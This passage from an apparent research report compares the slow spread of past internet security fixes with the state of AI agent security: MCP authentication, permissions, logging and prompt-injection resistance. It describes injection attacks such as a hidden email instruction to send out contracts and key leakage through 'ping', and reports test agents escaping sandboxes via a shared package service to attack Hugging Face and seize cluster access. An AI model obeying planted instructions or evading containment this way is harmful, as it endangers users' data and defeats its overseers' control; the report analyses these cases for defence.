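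Comparisons within a single retrofit are more informative, because the technology stays the same. Small sites on Cloudflare, which switched on HTTPS for free, were more than three times as likely to have it as those on GoDaddy. Android, which has one owner, moved to memory-safe languages far faster than the Linux kernel, which has many maintainers. Both comparisons suggest that a retrofit goes faster when a few organisations can switch on a cheap fix for everyone else than when each owner has to act.

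### IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI

That pattern came from the three cases, so it needs testing on others. The latest figures for four more transitions vary widely:

| Transition | Fix published | Coverage by use | Coverage by systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | 1998 | 42–50% of users | – |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | 36% of lookups checked | 7% of domains signed |
| RPKI | 2012 | – | 54% of IPv4 routes |
| Post-quantum key exchange | 2024, after browser trials from 2016 | 73% of human connections to Cloudflare | About 15% of servers behind Cloudflare |

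IPv6 mainly adds capacity, giving the internet far more addresses than the older IPv4, but like a security fix, it has to displace an entrenched protocol. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of users reaching Google over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. It had reached 49.56% the previous June. The regional address registry APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users and gets 42%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) suggests treating Google's and APNIC's figures as the likely range.

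IPv4 and IPv6 devices can't communicate directly, so a network that adopts IPv6 still needs a way to reach the IPv4 internet. APNIC explains that established operators wanted to get the most out of their investment in IPv4, while newer ones often found IPv6 cheaper. Its example is Reliance Jio's mobile network in India, a country where 72% of users now have IPv6. This fits the idea that a benefit beyond security, in this case lower costs, speeds adoption.

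DNSSEC lets the owner of a domain name sign its address records, so that a resolver, the server that looks up addresses for users, can check them for forgery. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts checking at 36% and signing at 7% in 2025. According to CircleID, the gap exists because an internet provider can turn on checking for all its customers by choosing their resolver, whereas signing depends on the operator of each domain.

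Signing is also risky, because a mistake can make a domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Several national registries, including those for Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, have automated the most error-prone step. The .com registry does not yet have the approval it needs to do the same from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system. If it automated this step, it could make signing much easier for the owners of .com's 159.4 million names, which make up 42% of all domains.

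RPKI protects the routes between networks. Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach, but the protocol they use doesn't verify these announcements, so one network can divert another's traffic by accident or on purpose. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that conflict with the record, a check called route-origin validation. PPC Land reports that 53.9% of IPv4 routes had valid records in 2025, but this figure doesn't show how many networks reject invalid routes. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) notes that the records also can't verify the path beyond the origin network.

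RPKI and DNSSEC both depend on other organisations checking the signatures, yet RPKI has spread much further. One likely reason is that tens of thousands of network operators, most with specialist staff, make the decisions about routes. By contrast, the .com figures imply that there are about 380 million domains, many owned by people who have never heard of DNSSEC.

### Post-quantum key exchange

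When a browser opens an HTTPS connection, it agrees on a secret key with the server. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the usual method of agreeing on that key, and an attacker can record traffic now to decrypt once such a computer exists. Post-quantum key exchange adds a method designed to resist quantum computers.

Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) traces the spread of post-quantum encryption. Chrome first tried it in 2016. Cloudflare enabled it by default on its own servers in October 2022, and Chrome did the same on desktop in March 2024. Chrome on Android and Firefox followed in November 2024, and Apple in October 2025. The share of human traffic to Cloudflare that it protected was under 3% at the start of 2024 and passed 50% in late October 2025. By December 2026 the share was 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up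 its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

On a logistic curve, the rise from 3% to 50% gives a growth rate (k) of about 1.9 per year, at which the share would go from 10% to 90% in 2.3 years. That curve predicts 89% for December 2026, but the actual share was 73%, so growth has slowed or is approaching a ceiling. At the rate of the rise from 50% to 73%, going from 10% to 90% would take nearly five years. If this slower rate continues, the share will reach 90% in spring 2028, about three and a half years after it passed 10%. That would still be faster than HTTPS in either browser over its whole transition.

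This case supports the pattern well because the change gives users only added security, and no public attack has forced it. Cloudflare writes that the largest number a quantum computer has factored "without cheating" is 15. But a few browser makers could turn on the new method in a software update, and connections to older servers fall back to the old method.

The same fix has spread much more slowly among origin servers, the customers' own machines from which Cloudflare fetches pages. About 15% supported it in September 2026, when about 70% of browser traffic used it. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns against comparing these figures directly, because the first counts servers and the second counts requests. Comparing two kinds of site is fairer. In autumn 2025, 39% of the 100,000 most popular domains supported the new method, many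 of them through large providers such as Amazon and Google, compared with 3.7% of Cloudflare's origin servers. Cloudflare explains that "many more people have to do something" to raise the origin-server figure.

Default settings probably helped the origin servers too. Their share rose tenfold between the start of 2025 and February 2026, while OpenSSL and other widely used encryption libraries were turning on the new method by default. Many operators therefore got it with an ordinary upgrade, without having to decide anything about quantum computers.

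### Where the pattern fails

IPv6 is the clearest exception. Ford reports 73% adoption in France and 10% in Spain, although a few large operators serve most customers in both countries. Firms that can change a default won't do so if they prefer the old system. SSH and IPsec are a different kind of exception because they spread one firm at a time.

The power to change a default also depends on how far adoption has gone. In 2005, a browser that warned about every HTTP page would have warned about most of the web, and users would have ignored the warnings or switched browsers. By 2026, Chrome could do this because so few HTTP pages remained. A forecaster who looks back and concludes that browser makers could force the change may therefore be crediting them with a power they gained from earlier HTTPS adoption.

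### Whether the early fixes were good enough

Bucknall and colleagues argue that even after secure internet protocols worked, they spread slowly for practical and economic reasons. The practical obstacles include the cost of deployment, slower performance, and the need to keep older systems working. The economic obstacles arise when an organisation could adopt a protocol but has too little incentive to. Firms also compare secure protocols with the insecure ones already in use, and may refuse to pay extra for security that they would have bought if no cheaper alternative existed.

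As evidence, Bucknall and colleagues cite HTTPS, IPv6, DNSSEC and RPKI, which all took far longer to spread than to specify. For years, HTTPS was used mostly for financial transactions, where payment-card rules required it. They credit free tools, changed defaults and mandates with the eventual growth of HTTPS.

Adoption may also have been slow because the early fixes weren't good enough. Bucknall and colleagues cite research that found HTTPS too complex to deploy even for experts. They count this as a practical obstacle, but a product that experts struggle to install could equally be called unfinished. Operating system developers similarly lacked a good enough fix before Rust. *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (Chan, Dash and colleagues, 2006) simulated internet providers' decisions to find which properties of a secure routing protocol would help it spread. This assumes that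 some designs are easier to adopt than others.

Post-quantum key exchange is the best evidence for the rival reading. In a 2018 trial by Google and Cloudflare, the larger messages of one method broke a small but significant share of connections, because some network equipment was built on the assumption that a browser's first message would fit in one packet. Cloudflare estimates that without such faults Chrome would have begun its rollout about five years earlier. The other method in the trial had small messages, but researchers completely broke its security in 2022, so anyone who had waited would have been right to do so.

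One way to weigh the two readings is to look at adoption after the fixes improved. Post-quantum key exchange spread quickly once Chrome had persuaded vendors to repair their equipment, and HTTPS grew faster after certificates became free and automatic. Both cases suggest that the quality of the fix had held adoption back. But DNSSEC grew slowly even after its tools improved greatly, according to APNIC. IPv6 is also mature, yet it still reaches only about half of users.

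Much of the early delay was therefore probably due to unfinished fixes, and much of the slow adoption afterwards was due to poor incentives. A forecaster who starts counting from a fix's first specification will overestimate how long people ignored a usable fix. This distinction matters a great deal for agents, because Bucknall and colleagues concede that many agent security problems still have no robust technical solution.

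### When mandates changed behaviour

The payment-card rules seem to have worked within their scope. Online shops used HTTPS for transactions years before most other sites used it for anything, and they had a strong reason to comply because they needed to accept cards. The rules did little for the rest of the web.

Two other measures produced mainly plans. The power grid's patching rule lets an operator meet its deadline with a dated plan, and the US request for memory-safety roadmaps was voluntary and covered only plans. Plans may help a regulator follow up, but nobody has shown that either measure sped up repairs. The 2015 federal HTTPS memorandum was better designed because anyone could check compliance by visiting a government site, but it covered few sites.

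With post-quantum encryption, much of the adoption came before the deadlines. In 2022, the US government set a 2035 target for full migration, and the NSA published guidelines with deadlines between 2030 and 2033. An executive order later set a 2030 deadline, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. Cloudflare (2026) had already reported in April that over 65% of its human traffic was protected, so the 2030 deadline can't explain most of the adoption so far. Governments still contributed a great deal, because the US standards institute, NIST, ran the competition that selected the new methods, and the earlier targets may have encouraged companies to prepare.

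A government can also change who pays for a failure without prescribing a fix. The contrast between British and American banks suggests that this can work, although the two countries differ in many other ways. In *The economics of cybersecurity*, Moore (2010) considers liability, safety regulation and compulsory disclosure, and recommends making companies disclose incidents in control systems. Disclosure would give owners and insurers better evidence of the risk, though it would not repair the controllers themselves.

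### When incidents changed behaviour

Incidents seem to matter most when they alarm an organisation that can change a default. In 2001, the Code Red worm spread through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server. Microsoft released its compiler check in 2002 and non-executable memory in 2004. This timing is consistent with Code Red having prompted both, though the compiler check may already have been in development when the worm struck.

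The Snowden disclosures may have had a similar effect on HTTPS, but other pushes followed so soon that no one can separate their effects. Incidents have changed industrial equipment much less. After Stuxnet, owners of older controllers still had no cheap way to add authentication, and many small utilities remained exposed long after the Unitronics attacks.

A scare in December 2026 may provide another test. On 2 December, three US cybersecurity agencies said they had received disclosures affecting some cryptography in use, although they saw no immediate, widespread threat from recent AI advances. The next day Cloudflare (2026) moved its target for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI. This is only a plan so far, and the hardest remaining part is replacing the certificates that prove a website's identity. GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare still needs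 approval before Chrome will trust its new certificates.

### Why so few cases can't settle the cause

With six conditions and three cases, at least one condition will probably seem to matter by chance. Suppose none of the conditions has an effect, and each case has a 50% chance of meeting each one. The chance that HTTPS meets a given condition and industrial systems don't is then one in four. If the six conditions are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows this pattern is 1 - (3/4)^6, or 82%.

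The conditions are not independent, which makes their effects even harder to separate. For example, a cheap fix that rarely interrupts anything is also easier for a vendor to turn on by default and for a government to require. The cases overlap too. Google promoted HTTPS through Chrome and its search engine, moved Android to Rust, and helped introduce post-quantum encryption. An apparent general rule about defaults might therefore partly reflect Google's wealth and unusually large security team.

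DNSSEC would provide better evidence because its default changed at different times in different places. APNIC notes that most of the registries that have automated it are in Europe, in countries where signing was already common, so a simple comparison with .com would be misleading. If ICANN approves automation for .com, researchers could compare the change in .com's signing rate with the change over the same period at registries that hadn't automated.

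## Measuring how secure agents are now

A forecast for agents has to start from how far protection has already spread. One figure can't capture that, because an agent needs several protections and different people control them. They fall into four layers:

- Authentication between agents and tools: a tool checks who is calling before it responds.
- Permissions and isolation: the agent can reach only the data and functions its task requires.
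- Logging and human approval: the system records what the agent does, and a person approves the riskiest actions.
- Model resistance: the language model ignores instructions hidden in the text it reads.

Suppose an attacker emails a company's agent a hidden instruction to send out the company's contracts. A resistant model would ignore the instruction. Even if the model obeyed, tight permissions would keep the agent from opening the contracts, an approval step would make it ask before sending them, and a log would help investigators afterwards. Authentication wouldn't help here, because the agent is a legitimate user of its tools, but it would stop a stranger from calling the contracts tool directly.

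The layers have reached different points on the four dates:

| Layer | Danger shown | Fix existed | Fix became cheap | Fix became the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Before MCP | March 2025 | 2025, on some hosts | Not yet |
| Permissions and isolation | 2023 | Before agents | Not yet | Not yet |
| Logging and human approval | 2023 | Before agents | Logging only | Not yet |
| Model resistance | 2022 | Partial fixes only | 2026, with some models | Not yet |

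Several of these dates are judgements. The 2023 date marks the first published attacks on applications that let a model call other software. Restricted permissions and logs are fixes that existed long before agents. Recording actions should take little effort, but every approval takes a person's time, and better tools can't eliminate that.

### MCP's security rules since 2024

MCP did not require authentication when Anthropic released it in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one computer. Developers then began putting MCP servers on the internet, where anyone who found the address could call them.

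The March 2025 version of the specification added OAuth, the standard behind "sign in with" buttons. OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. Authorisation was still optional, but remote servers that used it were supposed to follow OAuth. A June 2025 revision required servers to check that an access token was meant for them, so that a token for one service wouldn't work on another.

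An OAuth service must also identify which program is requesting access. Developers normally register their programs with the service in advance, which is impractical when thousands of servers have to work with many different agents. MCP therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which the agent's software registers itself with the server automatically. Bucknall and colleagues report that this required more expertise than many server developers had. In the November 2025 version, the preferred method is for the software's maker to publish a description of it at a web address that the server can check. Dynamic registration remains as a fallback for compatibility, much as browsers kept supporting HTTP after HTTPS appeared.

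Compatibility also shaped a dispute in April 2026 about servers that run on the user's computer. The company OX Security pointed out that MCP's official software takes the launch command from a configuration file and passes it to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the file can run any program on that computer. One proposed fix was to launch only verified servers that come with a published manifest. Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, which is designed for trusted configurations and leaves their protection to the maker of the agent's application. The fix would have stopped every existing local server from launching, and the number affected grows as developers build more of them.

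Even an agreed change takes time to reach servers. A July 2026 revision of MCP removed the handshake that used to open each session. Its spread shows how fast operators take up a new version, though it was not mainly a security fix. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed 1,000 randomly chosen entries from MCP's official registry. In November, about four months after the revision, 27% of the servers whose version they could identify supported it.

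In the same panel, 422 servers supported only the older protocol in October and still had a visible version in November. By then, 27 of them (6.4%) had added the new one. Sixteen of the 27 shared a single domain, and without that domain the monthly rate falls to 2.7%. Half of the old servers would have the new version after about 10 months at a constant 6.4% a month, or about 25 months at 2.7%. A constant rate is probably optimistic because some owners never act, as industrial patching shows. A year after the November 2025 version came out, 35% of the servers that answered the old handshake still replied with an earlier version.

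### How many servers require a credential

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers through search engines for internet-connected devices. Of these, 41% let anyone use their tools, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or key.

*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising, provides a newer and much larger count. In November 2026, the researchers tried to connect to 332,130 remote addresses without credentials. Servers at 101,363 of them listed their tools, while 159,724 required credentials. Excluding the rest, which did neither, 61% required credentials.

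Two smaller samples give very different results. In the official-registry panel, a third of the servers that responded in November blocked a caller without credentials. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) found that 63 of 76 reachable servers did so in June 2025.

| Count | Date | Servers that responded | Required a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
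| Sohail | June 2025 | 76 | 83% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 59% |
| Wang and colleagues | November 2026 | 824 | 33% |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | November 2026 | 261,087 | 61% |

Much of the spread probably comes from where the researchers looked. Most of the servers Sohail could reach were on Smithery, a hosting company that puts a login in front of its customers' servers. There, 53 of 56 servers required a credential, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere. Developers who care about security may choose Smithery, so this doesn't prove that the default login caused the difference. But it resembles what happened with HTTPS, where small sites were much more likely to have encryption if their host switched it on automatically.

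The registry panel's figures could also be too low, because the researchers tested only the opening exchange, and a server may ask for a credential later, when the agent calls a tool. This seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because Pouryousef and colleagues called read-only tools on 88,913 of the servers they counted as open and got a usable result from 90% of them.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 servers lacked OAuth. Some of those servers used fixed tokens or keys, although the paper sometimes describes them all as unauthenticated. In a scan on 21 July 2026, 106 of 464 servers exposed tools without requiring any credential. The audit left out servers that rejected the initial probes, so its sample leans towards open ones.

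Some servers, such as a public weather service, don't need a login, so the share that require a credential should level off below 100% even if security becomes excellent. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the open servers they sampled at random were tests or demonstrations, but one gave strangers access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal sales system. Padilla found 687 tools that were advertised as able to run operating-system commands and required no credential.

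These counts measure coverage by systems, and many of the servers are short-lived. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's July scan, 42% were gone three days later. No one has published coverage by use, which here means the share of tool calls that go to authenticated servers. It could be well above 60% if, as with HTTPS, the busiest servers belong to large companies.

### Logins that don't work properly

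Zhou and colleagues tested whether OAuth worked securely on servers that used it. They began with 2,428 such servers, of which 1,118 offered dynamic client registration. After removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test, they had 119. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in client registration.

In a typical registration flaw, the server lets anyone register a program and choose the address that will receive its login codes. An attacker registers a program with an address they control and sends the victim a login link. The victim sees the real service's login page and approves the request. The server then sends the code to the attacker.

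The 96.6% applies only to servers that offer dynamic registration and that outsiders could test. The researchers excluded 316 servers because companies restricted access to them, and those may be better protected. They also did not complete attacks that would touch real users' data, so they showed a missing check more often than a full account takeover. Still, finding flaws in all 119 servers makes it very hard to believe that most OAuth logins in MCP are sound. Forecasters who count logins are therefore measuring how widely a control has been adopted, even though it often fails.

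### What organisations say about permissions

"Least privilege" means giving a program only the access its task requires. Outsiders can't scan for this, so most of the evidence comes from surveys.

The research firm EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, a company that sells protection for agents. According to TechInformed, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least privilege. So at least 61% must have been confident without having the control that would justify it. Cequence says the other organisations relied on broad standing permissions, which some of them rarely or never reviewed.

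Checks at the moment an agent acts are about as rare. In the EMA survey, 34.2% of organisations checked at that point whether the agent was authorised. In Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report*, published with the security vendor Netskope, 23% said they enforced AI security at the point of action. Another 31% relied mainly on written policies and employees' compliance. Yet agents could write to email at 40% of organisations and to code repositories at 25%.

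For the AI Security Decisions Report, the security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked more than 300 security professionals which parts of their AI systems had dedicated controls, meaning controls set up specifically for that part. Three parts were the least likely to have them: the software that connects the model to its tools, the data flowing through the agent, and the credentials it acts with (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*). An organisation without a dedicated control may still have some protection, since respondents most often secured AI with general tools they already owned. But they also named the agent's data and credentials as their biggest worries, so many of them probably doubt that those tools are enough.

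### What organisations say about logging and approval

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent took. Similarly, just over 46% of respondents to the EMA survey could not easily produce a full record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days.

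In the same October article, 70% of respondents said that AI could now decide and act alone in cases that needed a person's approval a year earlier. This shows only that many organisations have relaxed approval over the past year, not how many still require it. A company that had stopped reviewing calendar changes but still approved every payment would answer yes, and some of the other 30% may never have required approval.

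A larger survey has a similar problem. Vanson Bourne, a market research firm, asked 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue about five kinds of AI. These included chatbots and older process automation, so the results don't measure AI agents specifically. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that, for each kind, more than half of respondents said it could act within set rules without routine review or complete whole processes without approval.

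Cybersecurity Insiders found that 91% of organisations learn what an agent did only after it has acted. Logs only record past actions, so the figure mainly reflects how few organisations review actions in advance, rather than poor logging.

If approval is really declining, this layer differs from every earlier retrofit, in which coverage rose or stalled. The likely reason is that approval removes much of the benefit of using an agent. Someone who has to confirm each of 200 steps may as well do the task themselves, and confirming steps without reading them provides little protection. Approval may therefore end up being required only for a few high-risk actions, such as payments, and a forecaster would need to specify those actions before measuring coverage.

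### Why these surveys overstate security

People who answer on an organisation's behalf usually know its policy better than its practice. EMA's Christopher Steffen described the gap in the firm's results as "between what's written down and what's enforced". People also tend to answer general questions generously, as the drop from 84% to 49% shows.

Respondents can't report on agents they don't know about. In the EMA survey, 47% of respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. Unsanctioned agents are probably the least likely to have careful controls, so leaving them out makes agents look more secure on average than they are.

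Surveys also count organisations, not agents. Suppose all organisations have the same number of agents. If a third of organisations apply least privilege to 60% of their agents and the rest don't use it, only 20% of all agents have the protection.

The surveys are also somewhat biased in the other direction, because a company that sells agent security benefits from showing large gaps and can choose questions that reveal them. This makes it hard to know whether a particular gap is exaggerated, but the bias is probably not large enough to reverse the conclusion that fewer respondents have full control than are confident they have it. With 202 respondents, random sampling error alone gives the 32.7% figure a margin of about six points either way.

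### What direct audits found

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four open-source agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. The best known, OpenClaw, is a general-purpose assistant that runs on the user's computer and can install new skills written by strangers. The others are a security-focused agent, a deliberately small one, and one that runs an existing agent inside a protective layer. They chose the most popular project of each type on GitHub, so the results do not come only from careless designs.

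All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model context, which makes prompt injection possible. All four also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may also be able to turn off the permissions. Operating systems avoid this by enforcing file permissions in a protected core that ordinary programs can't alter.

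Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses, but that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration. By the standard of the four dates, the fix for this layer exists but is not yet easy to apply. Four agents are too few to estimate what share of agents have these weaknesses, and the researchers deliberately left out coding assistants and other products whose makers control the environment more tightly.

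A broader review, the AI Risk Quadrant, scored 100 agents in the second quarter of 2026. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that 11% combined a large attack surface with strong defences. The review it describes rated agents on their exposure, potential damage and defences, although the article's headline says that only 11% "survive" a hostile document. The 11% figure can't be used as the share of agents that are secure, because an agent that can reach very little could be fairly safe and still fall outside it.

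### How often prompt injection succeeds

Developers measure how well a model resists planted instructions by putting them in web pages, files or messages and counting how often the agent follows them. They publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests.

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety over Opus 4.8 were in resistance to prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios run in Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The previous record was 2.6%, set by Anthropic's Mythos 5 a month earlier. Resistance to prompt injection is improving much faster than the security of servers' logins.

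The true success rate could be above zero even though no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Random sampling is a generous assumption, because real attackers choose their targets and methods. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, and a developer who puts the same model in a different agent may not have the same safeguards.

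A low rate per attempt can still be dangerous, because repeating an attack costs little. An attacker can send a thousand emails, or put one instruction on a page that thousands of agents will read. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 - (1 - p)^n

With p at 1% and 100 attempts, that is 1 - 0.99^100, or 63%. With 300 attempts it is 95%.

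However, attempts against the same agent are not fully independent. Suppose an attack always works in 1% of scenarios and never works in the other 99%. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. A 1% success rate per attempt is therefore consistent with anything from a 1% to a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, even if the attacker doesn't learn from failures.

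Older results suggest the truth lies in between. SuperAlign quotes results from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. If the attempts had been independent, their success rate would have passed 99.9% within 40, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts, so its resistance depended heavily on what it was doing.

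Attack success rates are hard to use when they don't state the number of attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser extension. Anthropic used an automated attacker that tries and combines many known techniques, so this is not a rate per attempt. Of the three developers VentureBeat compared in early 2026, only Anthropic published success rates by number of attempts. Nobody can yet rank the leading models on persistent attacks or calculate an average across them.

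Calculating a share for this layer would also require knowing which models deployed agents use. An organisation that keeps an old or cheap model gets none of the improvement in a new one, and no census records which agents have been upgraded. The share would not show whether the remaining failures can ever be eliminated.

### Starting shares for a forecast

The starting shares below are estimates for December 2026. The confidence level is a judgement of the chance that the true figure lies within the range.

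| Layer and measure | Starting share | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication: remote MCP servers that require a credential | 60% | 50–70% | 75% |
| Authentication: remote MCP servers whose login has no serious flaw | Unknown | – | – |
| Permissions: agents with least privilege | 20% | 10–30% | 60% |
| Logging: agents whose every action the owner can audit | 40% | 25–50% | 60% |
| Human approval: agents that need it for high-risk actions | Unknown | – | – |
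| Model resistance: agents that withstand persistent injection | Unknown | – | – |

The authentication estimate is based on the two largest counts, which agree closely. Its range excludes the registry panel's 33%, which is the main reason confidence in the estimate isn't higher. The permissions and logging estimates start from the surveys' figures of 33% and roughly 50% of organisations, and are then adjusted for agents that respondents missed and controls that cover only some agents. The adjustments are largely guesswork, because no one has compared survey answers with an inspection of the same organisations' agents.

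Multiplying these shares wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how many agents have every protection, because the first is a share of servers and the others are shares of agents, and because careful organisations probably adopt several protections together. But if the permissions estimate is right, at most about a fifth of agents have every protection.

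## Checking which lessons carry over to agents

The earlier retrofits are useful for forecasting only if the things that speed up or delay fixing agents are similar to those that affected them. This is doubtful because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, agents change much faster than older software did, and attackers now have agents too.

### Whether there is a fix to adopt

Site owners who put off HTTPS could have adopted a working remedy at any time, and developers who kept writing C have been able to switch to Rust since 2015. Owners of agents have no working remedy for prompt injection, so the time HTTPS or Rust took to spread might be little help in estimating how long prompt injection will take to fix.

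Developers can label text as data, train the model to prioritize real instructions, or try to detect attacks, but David C finds all of these partial remedies weak because each adds a distinction that the model doesn't inherently make. Filters for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. David C therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where the remaining risk is too high.

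*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. It bases this on the record of past defences. Researchers tried for years to make image-recognition models resist manipulated pictures, but attackers repeatedly got around their defences, and the same has happened with language models. The paper recommends that developers treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and enforce limits outside the model.

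David C wants developers to stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection. The systems researchers still draw on how processors and databases separate code from data, though they leave open whether a language model can do the same. He and the researchers disagree less about the remedy, since both want predictable, conventional software to decide which actions the model may take.

Newer models already resist most planted instructions, so a complete fix may be unnecessary for an agent that sorts newsletters. That resistance is less reassuring in an agent that approves payments, because an attacker can keep trying. Even a complete fix doesn't guarantee that systems will be repaired quickly. According to David C, few websites had dealt with SQL injection when attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of compromises and data leaks to bring better defaults.

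The objection therefore applies to some layers of protection much more than others. Authentication and logging have known fixes that still need to be adopted, so HTTPS is a reasonable precedent for them. Model resistance is closer to early protections against memory errors, such as stack canaries, which stopped many attacks without removing the underlying flaw. Restricting what a misled agent can do resembles the compensating controls that plant owners put around a controller they can't fix.

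### Designs that limit an untrusted model

One way to limit a model is to separate the agent's plan from the untrusted data it reads. A system called CaMeL does this with two models and an ordinary program (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*). Suppose a user asks an agent to send the June invoice to the address in Maria's latest email:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address, fetches the invoice and sends it.
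2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It tracks where each piece of data came from and checks each action against a security policy.

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send out the company's contracts, the agent won't send them. The program has no step that fetches contracts, and the model that read the instruction can't add one. But an attacker who writes in Maria's name could still supply a false address. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, so the policy can require the user to confirm it before the invoice goes out.

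This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Those results come from 2025 models, so the gap may be different now. Some requests also don't suit the design at all, which the average doesn't show. An agent can't plan "do whatever Maria asks in her email" before it reads the email. Agents often need to learn from what they read, such as the documentation for an unfamiliar program.

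Tracking the data also gets harder as a task goes on. When a model combines several sources, the tracking software can't determine which of them influenced the result, so it has to treat the result as if they all did. If an agent reads nine public documents and one confidential one, everything it writes afterward counts as confidential, even a meeting time copied from a public calendar. The user then has to approve repeated exceptions or accept that the agent can't finish many tasks.

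David C recommends a simpler rule, which comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do, so it couldn't open the user's files. The rule is easy to understand, but it prevents much of what people want from an email assistant.

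Someone also has to write the security policy. An Android app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but an agent's job changes with each request. Software also can't enforce "don't share sensitive data" until someone defines "sensitive". A second model could write the policy or judge each action, but attackers may be able to fool that model too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliably translating people's wishes into enforceable rules as an open research problem.

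A small gap in a policy can be enough for an attack. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running "ping", which checks whether another computer responds. A hidden instruction in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that ping performs. The systems researchers analysed this and ten other real attacks, and in all eleven, data moved somewhere it should not have. This suggests that access permissions alone are not enough, though the researchers chose the cases themselves, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

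A more serious objection is that capable models will break out of whatever contains them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards for the tests. It had put the agents in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but the sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. The agents used it to communicate with one another and make internet requests that their own restrictions would have blocked. They also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

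The systems researchers reply that the containment failed because of recognisable mistakes. OpenAI's restrictions covered the agents' direct connections but not the requests that the package service made for them, and supposedly isolated agents could all write to the same place. This diagnosis is convincing, but if a leading AI company made these mistakes, ordinary companies will probably make them too. The permissions layer is therefore roughly where HTTPS was before free certificates, with techniques that work but take a specialist to apply well.

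### How fast agents change

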